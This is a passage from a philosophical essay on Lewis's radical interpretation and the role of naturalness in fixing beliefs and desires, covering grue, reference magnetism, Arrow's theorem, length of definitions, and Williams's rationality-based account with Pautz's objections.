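With the new utilities, hitting has an expected utility of (0.49 × 9 + 0.01 × 49) / 0.5 = 9.8, and not hitting has (0.49 × 1 + 0.01 × 49) / 0.5 = 1.96. These are the same as the original figures, so Karl still hits. He still thinks things are almost certainly fine elsewhere, but now he would much prefer them to be horrible. His inductive habits are sound, and "strangers are suffering" isn't a gerrymandered thought. Only the presumption about basic desires rules this account out.

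The same presumption is a reason to reject a desire for a saucer of mud. A desire for the kangaroo soup conflicts with all three presumptions. Its content is unnatural, and Mary would need a very odd inductive habit to believe that she had some of the soup. But Schwarz points out that this desire is even more unusual than a desire for mud, so an interpreter could probably reject it without appealing to naturalness.

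An interpreter who attributes the Monday desire to Karl must also attribute odd beliefs to him. Suppose Karl would go on taking care of himself even if he found a birth certificate that gave a Monday as his birth date. To keep the Monday account, the interpreter has to say that Karl would disbelieve the certificate, and the presumption about inductive habits counts against that.

Fit partly settles even the case of the grue emeralds, because it covers what Karl would do if he dug up a green emerald in 2100. If he wouldn't be surprised, he probably wasn't expecting a blue one. To avoid this, Weatherson uses a version of "grue" that differs from "green" only for objects that neither the speaker nor anyone she talks to could have come across.

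Quaddition is the clearest case where naturalness decides by itself. The student has ordinary evidence and wants, and the quaddition account is wrong only about what she intends. Schwarz accepts that there may be some indeterminacy of this kind, but thinks it is nothing like the radical kind Putnam argued for. He suspects that little would remain if we dropped the simplifications in Lewis's model and considered other people, actual and possible, in the same state. That seems too optimistic about the bubble account, which an interpreter can extend to everyone, but the presumption about inductive habits rules that account out anyway.

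Some rival accounts fit all three presumptions. In both of Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's accounts of Karl's views about London and Copenhagen, he has ordinary thoughts and wants. If he has read weather records, the presumption about inductive habits might favour one account slightly, but Lewis never made it precise enough to distinguish a credence of 0.20 from one of 0.40.

### Breaking ties or counting votes

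So far, all the rival accounts have fitted Karl equally well, so it hasn't mattered whether the principles of humanity mainly break ties, as Elliott thinks, or can also outweigh fit. Hedden and Nebel read Lewis, in his 1974 paper, as holding that the best interpretation is the one that best balances charity and fit with behaviour.

Hattiangadi (2014), in *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation*, models this balance formally. Each constraint ranks every possible account of Karl from best to worst, and the interpreter has to combine the rankings into one. Elliott describes a later version with three imaginary voters. Charity judges accounts by whether Karl's beliefs are reasonable given his evidence, Rationalisation by whether his behaviour makes sense, and Naturalness only by their contents.

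The two methods can choose differently. Suppose Karl puts out a bowl for his neighbour's cat on all thirty evenings in June, but on the 3rd and the 19th the bowl is empty. On the 19th the cat is away at the vet, though Karl has no reason to think it will miss its dinner. Consider three accounts:

- **Forgetful:** Karl wants the cat fed every evening, and forgot the food twice.
- **Exact:** Karl wants the cat fed every evening except the 3rd and the 19th.
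- **Cruel:** Karl wants to torment the cat by feeding it until it trusts him and then giving it nothing.

Suppose Charity applies to Karl's basic desires as well as his beliefs, and ranks odd values above cruel ones. For now, suppose also that Rationalisation covers only what Karl actually did. The exact account makes sense of all thirty evenings. The cruel one makes sense of twenty-nine, if we suppose that Karl knew the cat was away on the 19th and had nobody to torment. The forgetful one makes sense of twenty-eight.

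| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Forgetful | Exact | Cruel |
| Rationalisation | Exact | Cruel | Forgetful |
| Naturalness | Forgetful | Cruel | Exact |

If fit comes first, the exact account wins because it fits best, so humanity is not needed to break a tie. If we instead compare the accounts two at a time and go with the majority of the criteria, the forgetful account beats each of the others two to one.

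Majority voting can fail to produce a winner. Suppose Naturalness moved the cruel account from second place to first. Forgetful would still beat exact, and exact would still beat cruel, but cruel would now beat forgetful. Other voting methods have other defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains a general result due to the economist Kenneth Arrow. We might want a method of combining rankings to respect unanimous preferences, to let no single voter always get their way, and to compare any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two. Except in the very simplest cases, no method that handles every possible set of rankings and always yields a consistent ranking can do all three.

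Hattiangadi concludes that nobody could work out Karl's beliefs and desires from the physical facts and a set of constraints. No single constraint is enough to identify the true account of him, because he isn't perfectly rational, and so some other account is more charitable. Arrow's theorem rules out combining several constraints. She considers various ways around the theorem and argues that none makes sense for interpretation.

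Putting fit first gets around the theorem because it drops the condition that no voter always gets their way. Dropping it would be unacceptable in an election, but an interpreter wrongs nobody by letting fit overrule naturalness. The main worry is that the best-fitting account could be wrong, as the exact account of Karl and the cat presumably is.

We could instead score each account on each constraint and add up the scores. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which don't show how much better one option is than another, so it doesn't apply to scores on a common scale. But then we have to say how much naturalness makes up for one empty bowl. Lewis never did, and Schwarz notes that he didn't even rank his constraints in any detail.

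Elliott has a different objection to the three voters, that they ignore most of the relevant facts. Charity depends only on the evidence Karl has had, and Rationalisation only on what he has done. Neither depends on what he would have done on other evidence, so those facts can't affect the result however we count the votes. But suppose that if someone had told Karl on the 3rd that the bowl was empty, he would have said "Oh no" and hurried back with food. This supports the forgetful account and counts against both of the others. Lewis's condition of fit includes facts like this, so even an interpreter who puts fit first can choose the forgetful account. The exact account could fit these facts as well only with extra beliefs to explain why Karl would have hurried back, and those would probably be odd enough for humanity to rule out. Elliott doesn't mind the voting metaphor, provided that the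 voters are fit and humanity, and fit comes first.

Lewis's wording supports both readings. In 1974 he wrote of striking a balance between his principles when no account satisfies them all perfectly. In *New Work* he says that the principles of humanity select among accounts that fit equally well, which sounds like breaking ties. A page later, he says that the student who takes up quaddition has to do something that "tilts the balance" in its favour. That phrase suggests weighing, but the example is compatible with both readings, because quaddition fits the student better once she has announced her plan.

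### The dispute over what Lewis held

Many readers have credited Lewis with reference magnetism about words, the view that a word means the most natural property that roughly matches how people use it. Weatherson counts the metaphysician Theodore Sider, Stalnaker and his earlier self among them. In *Against magnetism*, Schwarz (2014) argues that there is no evidence Lewis ever held this view. On Lewis's own theory, a sentence gets its meaning from a convention about when to utter it, and that convention rests on what speakers believe and expect of one another, so attitudes come before linguistic meaning. Lewis says as much in *Putnam's Paradox*, where he warns that he is discussing language only because Putnam did.

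Weatherson takes a middle position, on which naturalness affects what words mean, but indirectly. It affects what is reasonable, which affects what people believe and want, which affects what they mean. He thinks that "use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb that fails in extreme cases. For example, we could reinterpret everything people say as being about some mathematical structure, so that every statement came out true and every word stood for a very natural part of the structure. But suppose O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, and Daniels walks to the fridge. His walk makes sense if he wants a beer and now believes there is one in the fridge, but not if he has only learned a fact about a mathematical structure.

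Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, defend the older reading, drawing partly on Lewis's letters. They think conventions settle when whole sentences are true, and naturalness then helps to settle what the words refer to. Schwarz argues in his reply, *Lewis on magnetism*, that the letters are compatible with his view. In one, from 2001, Lewis writes that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires reference magnetism. Schwarz agrees that Lewis thought naturalness helps to fix the contents of thoughts, and so indirectly the meanings of words. He is less sure what to make of a footnote in Lewis's "Many, but Almost One", which says that some things are by nature more eligible than others as "referents or objects of thought". In the comments, he says he is 80 to 90% confident in his reading, and about 99% confident that Lewis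 didn't endorse the theory in *Putnam's Paradox*.

Janssen-Lauret and MacBride agree with Schwarz on the main point for interpreting Karl, which is that Lewis needed naturalness for thoughts before he needed it for words. Their dispute does affect how much we can learn from the remark about trading off in *Putnam's Paradox*. If Schwarz is right, the remark is very weak evidence of how much misfit Lewis would have accepted to get more natural beliefs and desires.

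Stalnaker raises a problem that remains whoever is right about the texts. Someone interpreting a language can ask which of several properties is the most natural one for a predicate like "green" to stand for. Someone interpreting Karl has only his dispositions and has to assign him sets of possible worlds, so it is unclear what naturalness would constrain. Stalnaker considers allowing only those sets of worlds that some theory with natural predicates could pick out. He thinks this would be too weak, because an interpreter can make up for odd beliefs with odd desires without using any of the forbidden sets. In Mary's case, for example, "ordering soup will bring me mud" contains no unnatural predicates.

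Lewis took the contents of belief to be properties that a person believes himself to have, such as living in a world where all emeralds are green. But as Weatherson observes, everything in such a world has that property, emeralds and elephants included, so sharing it hardly makes things alike. The same is true of living in a world where all emeralds are grue. So naturalness can favour the first belief over the second only if it depends on more than how much the things with each property resemble one another.

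## Deciding how natural a content is

Lewis needed a measure of naturalness that applies to "lives in a world where all emeralds are green" as well as to "green". Resemblance alone doesn't supply one, so he used the length of a definition. A few properties are perfectly natural, meaning that no property is more natural. The longer another property's shortest definition in terms of those few, the less natural it is. We can spell out a whole sentence in the same basic terms, so the measure also covers what someone believes or wants.

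In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis leaves it to physics to discover the perfectly natural properties. Other properties connect to these by "chains of definability". The chains to cats, pencils and puddles are long, and those to utterly miscellaneous classes are far longer. In *New Work*, Lewis considered the cruder test of whether a property has a finite definition, but thought it would let in too many highly unnatural properties.

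Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, reconstructs the language Lewis seems to have had in mind for defining properties. It has a predicate for each perfectly natural property, plus logical words such as "and", "not", "all" and "is identical to". We can then score a property by counting the connectives in its shortest definition, with higher scores meaning less natural. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, the property of having both gets a score of 1, for the "and" in its definition.

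### Green and grue, symbol by symbol

Suppose that everything is either green or blue, and that our language has just two basic predicates, "green" and "examined" (short for "somebody examines it before 2100"). We may also use "and", "or" and "not", and we count words but not brackets. "Green" takes one symbol. The shortest definition of "grue" takes eight:

(green and examined) or not (green or examined)

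Now suppose that the two basic predicates are "grue" and "examined". "Grue" takes one symbol, and the shortest definition of "green" takes eight:

(grue and examined) or not (grue or examined)

So counting symbols can't favour green until something else has settled which predicates are basic. Otherwise interpreters could invent a one-symbol predicate for any content they liked. Lewis met the same problem with laws of nature, which he took to be part of the simplest and most informative theory of the world. A physicist could make any theory look simple by inventing a predicate that applies to things only if the theory is true, and then saying that something satisfies it. Lewis answered that basic predicates must stand for perfectly natural properties. He left open what makes a property perfectly natural. What makes it natural might be a universal, something literally present in each thing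 that has the property, or a basic fact about resemblance or about naturalness itself.

Green isn't perfectly natural by Lewis's standards, so comparing it with grue means comparing two long physical definitions. The only definition of "grue" we know how to write uses "green", so it contains the whole definition of "green" and more. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, accepts arguments of this kind as far as they go, but points out that they don't guarantee their conclusion, because the odd property could have an unrelated definition that is just as short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* also reports Theodore Sider's worry that green and grue may both have only infinite definitions and so come out equally natural. It adds that philosophers broadly accept length as at least a rough guide to naturalness.

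### The distance from physics to friendship

The encyclopedia gives "being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules" as an example of a more natural property than "being a cappuccino". Most of what people want is closer to the less natural example. Money, friendship and pain would have very long physical definitions, if they have any, and Williams admits to having no idea what a physical definition of shoes or string would look like.

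A long definition doesn't affect which of two candidates is more natural when both share it. "Friendship" and "friendship with people not born on a Monday" both need the whole definition of friendship, and the second adds a condition. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, suggests that when we compare two theories in biology, the long definitions that lead down to physics should roughly cancel out.

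They don't cancel out if the rival content is about something else. Suppose Karl is deciding whether to visit his friend Ann. On the sensible account, he wants the friendship to last, and visiting has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.3 for staying at home. On the rival account, he wants only that the universe contain a particle with a certain combination of mass and charge, one that no particle near him has. He values worlds with such a particle at 1 and all others at 0. He is 90% sure there is one if he visits Ann, and 30% sure if he doesn't.

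The expected utilities are the same as before. If we scale Karl's original utilities to lie between 0 and 1, Lewis's method of rearranging worlds lets us match them for every choice he might face, because nothing he sees or does depends on a particle in a distant galaxy. The desire for the particle can be defined with two basic predicates and a couple of logical words, while defining friendship might take volumes. If we measure naturalness by length of definition, the particle is a much more natural thing to want than friendship. The presumption about inductive habits still rules this account out, since Karl has no reason to connect visits to Ann with exotic particles. But naturalness, measured this way, favours the kind of absurd desire it was supposed to help rule out.

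Williams shows that measuring naturalness by length of definition can make a theory of language assign badly wrong meanings. Suppose the sentences that a community finds too obvious to question could all be true together in a world with finitely many things. A theorem of the logician Leon Henkin then gives us a way to interpret each of them as a truth about numbers. We could write out this interpretation by listing the numbers each predicate applies to. The list would be very long, but its length wouldn't depend on physics. Now suppose a world is exactly like ours from the quarks up, but its quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of smaller particles still. Each added layer lengthens the physical definitions of "human" and "table" but not the list of numbers. With enough layers, the numerical interpretation has the shorter definitions, so the theory implies that people who live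 just as we do are talking about numbers. Williams adds that we have no grounds for thinking our own world has few enough layers to avoid this result.

The argument assumes that an interpretation only has to make the obvious sentences true. It therefore threatens Lewis's account of Karl less, because Karl's beliefs and desires also have to make sense of what he does. But it seems wrong that the existence of something smaller than quarks should affect how eligible friendship is as an object of desire.

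Pain raises a different difficulty for judging naturalness by the length of a definition. Gómez Sánchez, in *Naturalness by Law* (2022), starts from the common assumption that humans, chickens and octopuses can all be in pain despite being physically very different. A physical definition of pain would then be a list of alternative physical states. Crossing some states off the list makes the definition shorter, but the property it defines is clearly less natural. Defining pain by its causes and effects doesn't help, because we can shorten that definition too, by leaving out one cause and one effect.

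So if Karl wants animals not to suffer, definition length favours an account on which he doesn't mind about octopuses. If he has never thought about octopuses, his behaviour so far may not tell the two accounts apart. His reaction to learning that an octopus was in pain might, but an interpreter could try to explain it away by attributing an odd belief to him. Dorr and Hawthorne (2011), in *Natural Properties*, list a simple definition and a contribution to similarity as separate marks of a natural property. Pain contributes to similarity but lacks a simple definition.

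### Counting some large-scale properties as basic

Williams examines three ways of saving eligibility if definitions from physics don't work. One is to deny that all perfectly natural properties belong to physics. Biologists and geologists also find laws, causes and real similarities, so some of the properties they study might be perfectly natural.

This would help with some human values. If pain is on the basic list, it takes one symbol and "pain in animals other than octopuses" takes several, and the existence of smaller particles doesn't change either count. It would help less with money or courage. Williams points out that we would still have to use the vocabulary of the sciences to define artefacts and ethical terms that both describe and evaluate.

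The interpreter could put psychology and the social sciences on the list too, but belief and desire would probably be among the basic properties of psychology, and Lewis wanted to explain them in other terms. Even friendship is a problem, since being someone's friend partly involves wanting things for them. Counting biological properties as perfectly natural also raises problems in metaphysics. Philosophers who follow Lewis usually expect perfectly natural properties to vary independently, but two creatures that are physically exactly alike presumably can't differ biologically. And if species are perfectly natural, their vague boundaries seem to make the world itself vague. Williams thinks this is a lot to change about our picture of reality in order to explain what words mean.

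Gómez Sánchez has a further objection to taking the naturalness of large-scale properties as a basic fact. Water molecules resemble one another because they are water molecules, and also because each has two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom. If the naturalness of being a water molecule is a basic fact, these two explanations of the same resemblance are unconnected.

She proposes that a property is natural if it figures in a law of nature. She counts as a law any generalisation that captures a real pattern and that we rely on for prediction and explanation, including the equations of physics. "Spinach is iron-rich" may qualify, which would make being spinach a natural property. Pain counts as natural because it figures in the generalisations of psychology, however many physical forms it takes, and money could presumably count because it figures in those of economics.

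This looks like the most promising version of the idea for human values. But Lewis defined laws using natural properties, so anyone who defines natural properties using laws needs a different account of laws. Gómez Sánchez builds her account from fundamental physical properties and definitions linking one level to another. Her basic definition of naturalness is also all-or-nothing, so we would need another way to compare two contents that both involve natural properties. And people care about things that don't appear in any useful generalisation, such as one family's idea of a proper Christmas.

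### Relying on comparisons alone

Another response drops the basic list and the counting, and takes "more natural than" as the basic notion. The reason is that we are less sure of any physical definition of green or grue than we are that green is the more natural of the two. Williams notes that this wouldn't require a bottom level of physics, because properties could get more and more natural without end.

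If we treat comparisons of naturalness between values as basic, we can say directly that wanting a long life is more natural than Lewis's gerrymandered desire about Mondays, and that pain is more natural than pain in animals other than octopuses. But we then have nothing to appeal to when people disagree, for example about whether wanting people to get what they deserve is more natural than wanting them to have equal shares. Definitions would in principle give them something to calculate. Gómez Sánchez's objection about water molecules also applies here, and the comparisons don't tell us how to rank whole accounts.

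### Using the interpreter's own language

The remaining response is to give up naturalness but still measure the length of definitions, using a language we already speak. In English, "money", "friendship" and "pain" are one word each, while the particle that Karl supposedly wants takes a phrase to describe.

This gives sensible results for people much like the interpreter, but it brings back the problem about grue, because the result again depends on whose vocabulary we use. Williams also objects that English includes "refers" and "believes", which makes Lewis's project of explaining meaning and thought in other terms circular. Another of Williams's objections is that English has the word "that", which can pick out almost anything we can draw attention to, however gerrymandered.

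The most serious objection for values is that the method can misinterpret people who divide things up slightly differently from English speakers. Suppose French speakers applied "vert" to a range of colours a little bluer than the ones English speakers call green. Then "vert" should mean that bluer range, but "green" is shorter than any English description of that range, so the method is biased towards translating "vert" as "green". Similarly, suppose a community has a word for a relationship like friendship, except that it includes trading partners and excludes people one only drinks with. An English-speaking interpreter would tend to say they want friends, and to treat their indifference to drinking companions as a mistake. Williams also imagines speakers in a world made of an alien substance, who talk about things that English may have no way of describing.

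Williams suggests that we could remove the words for meaning and thought from English, drop words that rest on confusions, and add a word for every near neighbour of an arbitrary distinction, so that the bluer green gets its own word. Williams also suggests the combined vocabulary of physics, chemistry and biology, which is more neutral but again leaves money and friendship undefined. Adding neighbours deals with "vert", but adding all the neighbours of "friendship" may also create single words for some odd desires.

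It still seems arbitrary to start from English rather than Swahili. Williams, drawing on the philosopher Hartry Field, answers that every country needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but doesn't need a deep reason for choosing the left. Similarly, if two ways of assigning meanings to words give every whole sentence the same truth conditions, the choice between them may be a convention. That is reasonable for words, but much less so when two starting languages lead to different accounts of what someone wants, because it matters to the trading community whether we help them find drinking companions or business partners.

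We could instead take the standard from the person we are interpreting. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers observes that naturalness seems to matter more for "mass" than for "weight", and less still for "Canberra", which reflects speakers' expectations about how natural each thing is. He discusses a case he attributes to John Hawthorne, in which "Europe" refers to a tidy rectangle because the real outline is so convoluted. Someone who wanted to live in Europe might then satisfy that desire by living in Algiers. Chalmers concludes that naturalness shouldn't overrule what informed people would say on reflection, though it may help where their dispositions don't settle the matter, as with addition and quaddition. This fits values well, since somebody who wants gold usually wants the real metal and not a lookalike, while somebody who wants to move to Canberra doesn't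 care whether its boundary is natural. But this approach requires us to know what people expect before we have finished interpreting them.

### Whether logical words can be natural

The definition of "grue" from "green" took eight symbols using "and", "or" and "not". With only "and" and "not", the shortest definition takes eleven. With "if and only if", it takes three ("green if and only if examined"). A definition's length therefore depends on the logical words as well as the basic predicates. Williams thinks the choice between some sets of connectives may be only a convention. Lewis's theory covers only properties, but Sider holds that logical notions can also be more or less natural.

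Sud argues in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* (2022) that anyone who uses natural properties to settle what words mean should agree with Sider. Suppose our language can't express some property. We can then invent a deviant meaning for "there is" that works normally with every property we can express, but not with that one. For example, saying that something has the property would mean that monkeys fly. Since we have no way to say that something has the property, all our sentences and predicates keep their meanings, so natural properties can't rule the deviant meaning out. Sud also gives a deviant but perfectly natural meaning to a predicate that applies to nothing, such as "unicorn", and adjusts the logical words to compensate.

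These results are about the meanings of words, and they leave the meanings of whole sentences unchanged, so they wouldn't change which worlds Karl wants to be in. A restricted "everything" is more worrying because, as Williams says, wanting there to be no suffering at all is quite different from wanting there to be none in some region. Williams thinks that our caring about being able to have unrestricted desires is reason enough to allow unrestricted meanings. That explains why we would like our theory to allow such desires, but not how to tell whether Karl has one.

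### From single properties to a whole utility function

Even with a score for each property, an interpreter has to compare whole accounts of what Karl values. Williams proposes adding up the scores of everything a theory of a language assigns to its words. We can try the same with desires. Suppose three accounts disagree about what Karl wants from work, friends and health, and these are the lengths of the definitions:

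| What Karl wants from | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Friends | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Health | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| Total | 130 | 67 | 79 |

Account B has the lowest total, so it wins. But if we could only say which content is more natural in each row, as on the comparisons-only view, we would get a cycle: A beats B on work and health, B beats C on work and friends, and C beats A on friends and health. Williams uses a case with this structure, about the words "rock", "tree" and "human", to argue that ranking properties isn't enough. Williams thinks anyone drawn to a basic notion of comparison would do better to apply it to whole theories from the start, though few people are likely to find that attractive.

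Adding up the lengths of desires penalises accounts that attribute many of them. Eight ordinary desires of length 10 total 80, which is worse than a single gerrymandered desire of length 60. Taking the average reverses this result, but it lets an interpreter improve a mad account's score by adding short, trivial desires. We would also have to decide whether to count the definition of "person" once or every time a desire mentions people.

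The strength of a desire presumably matters too. An account might give Karl ordinary values plus a version of Lewis's Monday desire so weak that it never changes what he does. Simply adding up the lengths counts the Monday desire in full, however weak it is. If each length were weighted by the strength of the desire, the Monday desire would add almost nothing to the total, but an interpreter could then credit Karl with any number of faint and peculiar desires while barely increasing it.

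## Asking why natural contents should win

Even if an interpreter could perfectly rank every account of Karl by naturalness, we could still ask why the most natural account should be the true one. Schwarz raises this question about grammars. Two grammars of English can give every sentence the same truth conditions while assigning different things to individual words. We could stipulate that the real grammar assigns the most natural things, but we could just as well choose the second most natural or the least natural, and Schwarz sees little point in any such stipulation.

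The same objection applies to Karl. For Lewis, Karl wants a long life rather than the gerrymandered alternative about Mondays, partly because a long life is the more natural thing to want. Someone else could adopt the rule that the second most natural candidate wins. Both rules break ties, so the fact that naturalness breaks ties doesn't make it a guide to what Karl wants. Williams finds it odd that fundamental properties should matter to what speakers mean when no speaker knows anything about them. On Lewis's view, what the ancient Romans meant depended partly on how the things they talked about are related to charge, which they had never heard of.

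Williams describes a "flat-footed" reply, which says that we judge theories mainly by their predictions. If Lewis's rule gives plausible results about what people mean, and does better than its competitors, we have reason to believe it. On this view, the importance of naturalness is a discovery and needs no further explanation.

To test this reply, Williams imagines two theorists. Sandy uses Lewis's standard, and Cate uses a rule of the same form but with a scrambled list of basic properties. For example, we could pair up everything in the world and call a thing "charged" in Cate's sense if its partner is charged. If we instead pair up worlds, swapping each normal world with a strange one, Cate would conclude that Karl wants to be rich only if things are bizarre in distant galaxies. That is plainly wrong, so the flat-footed reply does give us a reason to prefer Sandy's standard, but only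 because we already know roughly what Karl wants. The reply also needs Sandy's predictions to be good, and they may not be. If we measure naturalness by the length of a physical definition, a desire for an exotic particle counts as more natural than a desire for friendship.

### Doing without the general principle

Schwarz would rather drop the principle that contents are objectively natural than defend it. Lewis defined beliefs and desires by their roles in everyday psychology, which includes many particular assumptions, such as that people don't believe soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis derived these assumptions from the principle, but Schwarz thinks that we could keep them without it, and that ordinary charity may already exclude most of the strange rival accounts.

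Schwarz also doubts that the general assumption belongs to everyday psychology. If it did, fundamental physics, which Lewis trusted to discover the natural properties, would ultimately settle what Mary wants for lunch. Suppose physicists found that the kangaroo soup has a shorter physical definition than ordinary soup. Nobody would conclude that Mary had wanted the kangaroo soup all along. This seems a good reason not to tie desires to physics, but we still need some general principle, because there are endlessly many gerrymandered desires and people can usually tell that one is odd the first time they hear it. Schwarz leaves room for such a principle when he says that an analysis of thought might use our own subjective notion of naturalness.

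Naturalness sometimes seems to settle what a word means, as in the familiar story that whales turned out not to be fish because "fish" had always stood for a natural kind. Schwarz doesn't believe the story, but he thinks that even if it were true, the better explanation would be that naturalness was part of what speakers meant. Competent speakers would know that a fish has to resemble other fish in its biology. If naturalness fixed meanings independently of what speakers understood, words could have secret meanings. Someone could introduce "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration, and it might come to mean only members of the administration, without anyone knowing.

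These secret meanings arise only if naturalness can overrule what speakers mean. Schwarz points out in *Reference Magnetism* that the usual argument for magnetism is that a word's use leaves several candidate meanings open, yet the word has a definite meaning. This shows at most that naturalness decides among the meanings that use leaves open.

### Simplicity as the reason

Williams thinks Lewis had a deeper reason for appealing to naturalness. In 1975, before he believed in natural properties, Lewis held that the right grammar for a population is the best one by our ordinary standards for judging theories. He worried that this made the facts about words no more objective than those standards. Simplicity is one of those standards, and his later account of laws gave him an objective way to measure it. A theory's simplicity is measured by its length in a language whose basic predicates stand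 for perfectly natural properties.

Williams applies that measure to grammars. Suppose a grammar has a clause that applies the French word "blanche" to white things. Written out in the basic language, the clause contains the whole definition of "white", and it would be longer if it assigned the word some gerrymandered relative of white instead. The total length of the clauses is therefore, apart from a constant, the total length of the definitions of everything the words stand for. So the simplest grammar is also the one with the most natural meanings, and we don't need a separate rule favouring naturalness.

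Appealing to simplicity is a much better answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because in every subject we prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. It also explains how we can find out what words mean, because the true grammar is by definition the one that our methods would select if we applied them perfectly. Williams credits the philosopher Paul Boghossian with the point that this helps only someone theorising about other people. Mary can know that she wants soup without comparing theories of herself.

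Williams makes the argument about language, but we can extend it to Karl. A theory of Karl has to state both C and U, and gerrymandering either one makes the theory longer. Simplicity therefore supports natural desires as much as natural beliefs, but it doesn't favour the most natural content for each desire. Suppose Karl has a superstition about lucky days, which he picks out by a complicated formula. We need the formula to state his beliefs, and reusing it to state his desire to be married on a lucky day adds little to the theory's length.

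A more serious difficulty is that the explanation of how we find things out works only if people actually use the standard in the definition. Nobody judges a theory about a friend by writing it out in the vocabulary of physics. Using ordinary language instead would make the standard depend on the interpreter's vocabulary again.

### What induction can and can't support

Weatherson, who ties naturalness to what is reasonable, distinguishes two kinds of naturalness that Lewis treated as one. A property is metaphysically natural if its instances really resemble one another and it figures in basic laws. It is epistemically natural if people can reasonably generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones without first having evidence that doing so is safe. Colours are easy to generalise about but play no central role in the laws of nature. The property of being an electron does play a central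 role in those laws, but it is not easy to generalise about. If we know that electrons form a natural kind, we can measure the mass of one and draw conclusions about the rest, but Weatherson doubts that this would be rational if we didn't know it.

He argues that everyone needs the epistemic kind. Let "grurple" apply to things that are green if we have observed them and purple if we haven't. Every emerald we have seen is green, and it is also grue and grurple. If our evidence supported all three generalisations equally, we would have as much reason to expect the next emerald to be blue or purple as to expect it to be green. The same would be true of everything else, so we could never learn from experience. That is absurd, so some properties must be better to generalise about than others.

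For beliefs, this answers the objection about the second most natural candidate, because a rule that favoured that candidate would give Karl expectations that his evidence doesn't support. The argument also doesn't require physics to determine what people think, since Weatherson allows that epistemic naturalness may depend on how human beings actually generalise.

It gives much less support to natural desires. Suppose Karl grows emeralds in a workshop and values a world by how many green emeralds it contains. On a rival account, he values a world by how many grue emeralds it contains, where "grue" now means green if people could come across the thing and blue if they couldn't. He expects 40 green emeralds nearby if he works today and 10 if he doesn't. He is also confident that distant galaxies contain 1,000 emeralds, all green.

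| What Karl values | If he works | If he rests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green emeralds | 1,040 | 1,010 | 30 |
| Grue emeralds | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Karl would make the same choices on both accounts, as long as he thinks his actions have no bearing on the colour of distant emeralds. Both accounts also give him the same beliefs and faultless inductive habits. So nothing about induction counts against the grue account, though the difference between the accounts would matter to anyone who could colour distant emeralds on Karl's behalf.

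Induction still counts against the kangaroo soup, which needs odd beliefs to go with it, but the grue emeralds need none.

### Making the agent as rational as possible

Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, summarises a theory that starts from facts about justification and derives the role of naturalness from them. The metal strip in a thermostat represents the room's temperature because its function is to bend as the temperature changes. In roughly the same way, perceptual states represent the things they have the function of responding to, and motor states represent the movements they have the function of producing. Desires need a different treatment, because someone can want world peace and fail to bring it about without anything in their head malfunctioning.

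Williams therefore also treats as basic the facts about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action. On this view, the correct interpretation of someone is the one that makes them most rational. Rationality here includes both structural rationality, such as having consistent beliefs and taking suitable means to one's ends, and substantive rationality, which is responding to the reasons there are.

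Pautz's review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the theory with Sally, a prehistoric woman who has no language. An enemy throws a rock at her and she moves out of the way. On a perverse account, she believes that the rock is flying away from her, wants it to hit her, and thinks that moving will magically make it turn round. That account is consistent and explains her movement. But her perceptions give her a reason to believe that the rock is coming towards her, and she has a reason to want to avoid pain, so the ordinary account makes her more rational.

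Naturalness is supposed to matter because people try to explain what they observe, and only some properties are fit to explain anything. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, argues that if we assigned bizarre contents to Sally's concepts, she would be using properties that are no good for explanation, and so would be responding less well to her reasons. The second most natural candidate loses to the most natural one because it would generally make for worse explanations.

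The philosopher Imogen Dickie objects by describing a case in which red balls turn upwards only because a demon keeps hitting them with a tennis racquet. Redness explains nothing there, so a bizarre substitute for it seems no worse. Yet Dickie thinks Sally can still have definite thoughts about the ball she is watching. Williams replies that "all red balls turn upwards", though false, is still a good candidate explanation of what Sally has seen. This seems right, but it means a property's fitness to explain can't depend on what it actually explains in Sally's world.

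The derivation is also narrow. Pautz (2021) points out that it covers only concepts people use in explanations, which excludes "plus" and "game". Suppose two candidate meanings for "game" differ only in one remote possible world, whose description is too long for Sally to understand. It is unclear how her rationality could favour either. Williams suggests that Sally could build up arithmetic from logic, which would deal with "plus", but offers no specific account of "game" and leaves its meaning to be settled by the interpretation as a whole. Much of what people want involves concepts more like "game" than "electron", so this is a large gap in any defence of natural desires.

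Pautz has three further objections, mostly about belief:

- **Consciousness.** Williams bases Sally's reasons on the functions of her perceptual states, which may depend on their history. Imagine an exact duplicate of Sally that comes together by chance in a world without other living things. On Pautz's view, it would have the same experience of a red, round thing, and so the same reason to believe that one is there. Williams denies that it would have any such reason, while admitting that it takes some effort to resist the thought that its experience represents something.
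- **Hidden facts.** As first stated, the theory required a separate inner state for each belief. Pautz imagines someone with experiences and dispositions just like ours, but whose brain is a network that doesn't divide up in this way. Williams concedes that this person could have beliefs, and revises the theory so that the form of an interpretation depends on how the creature thinks, whether in something like sentences, maps or another format. But Williams still holds that inner workings matter. If a creature had our experiences but produced every response from a giant look-up table, it would be "as dumb as a toaster".
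- **Language.** Pautz thinks that no ordinary human without a language could believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. Williams disagrees. A herder without language could remember each sheep entering a pen and shut the gate after the eleventh. With a vastly better memory, the herder could do the same with much larger numbers.

### What makes a desire reasonable

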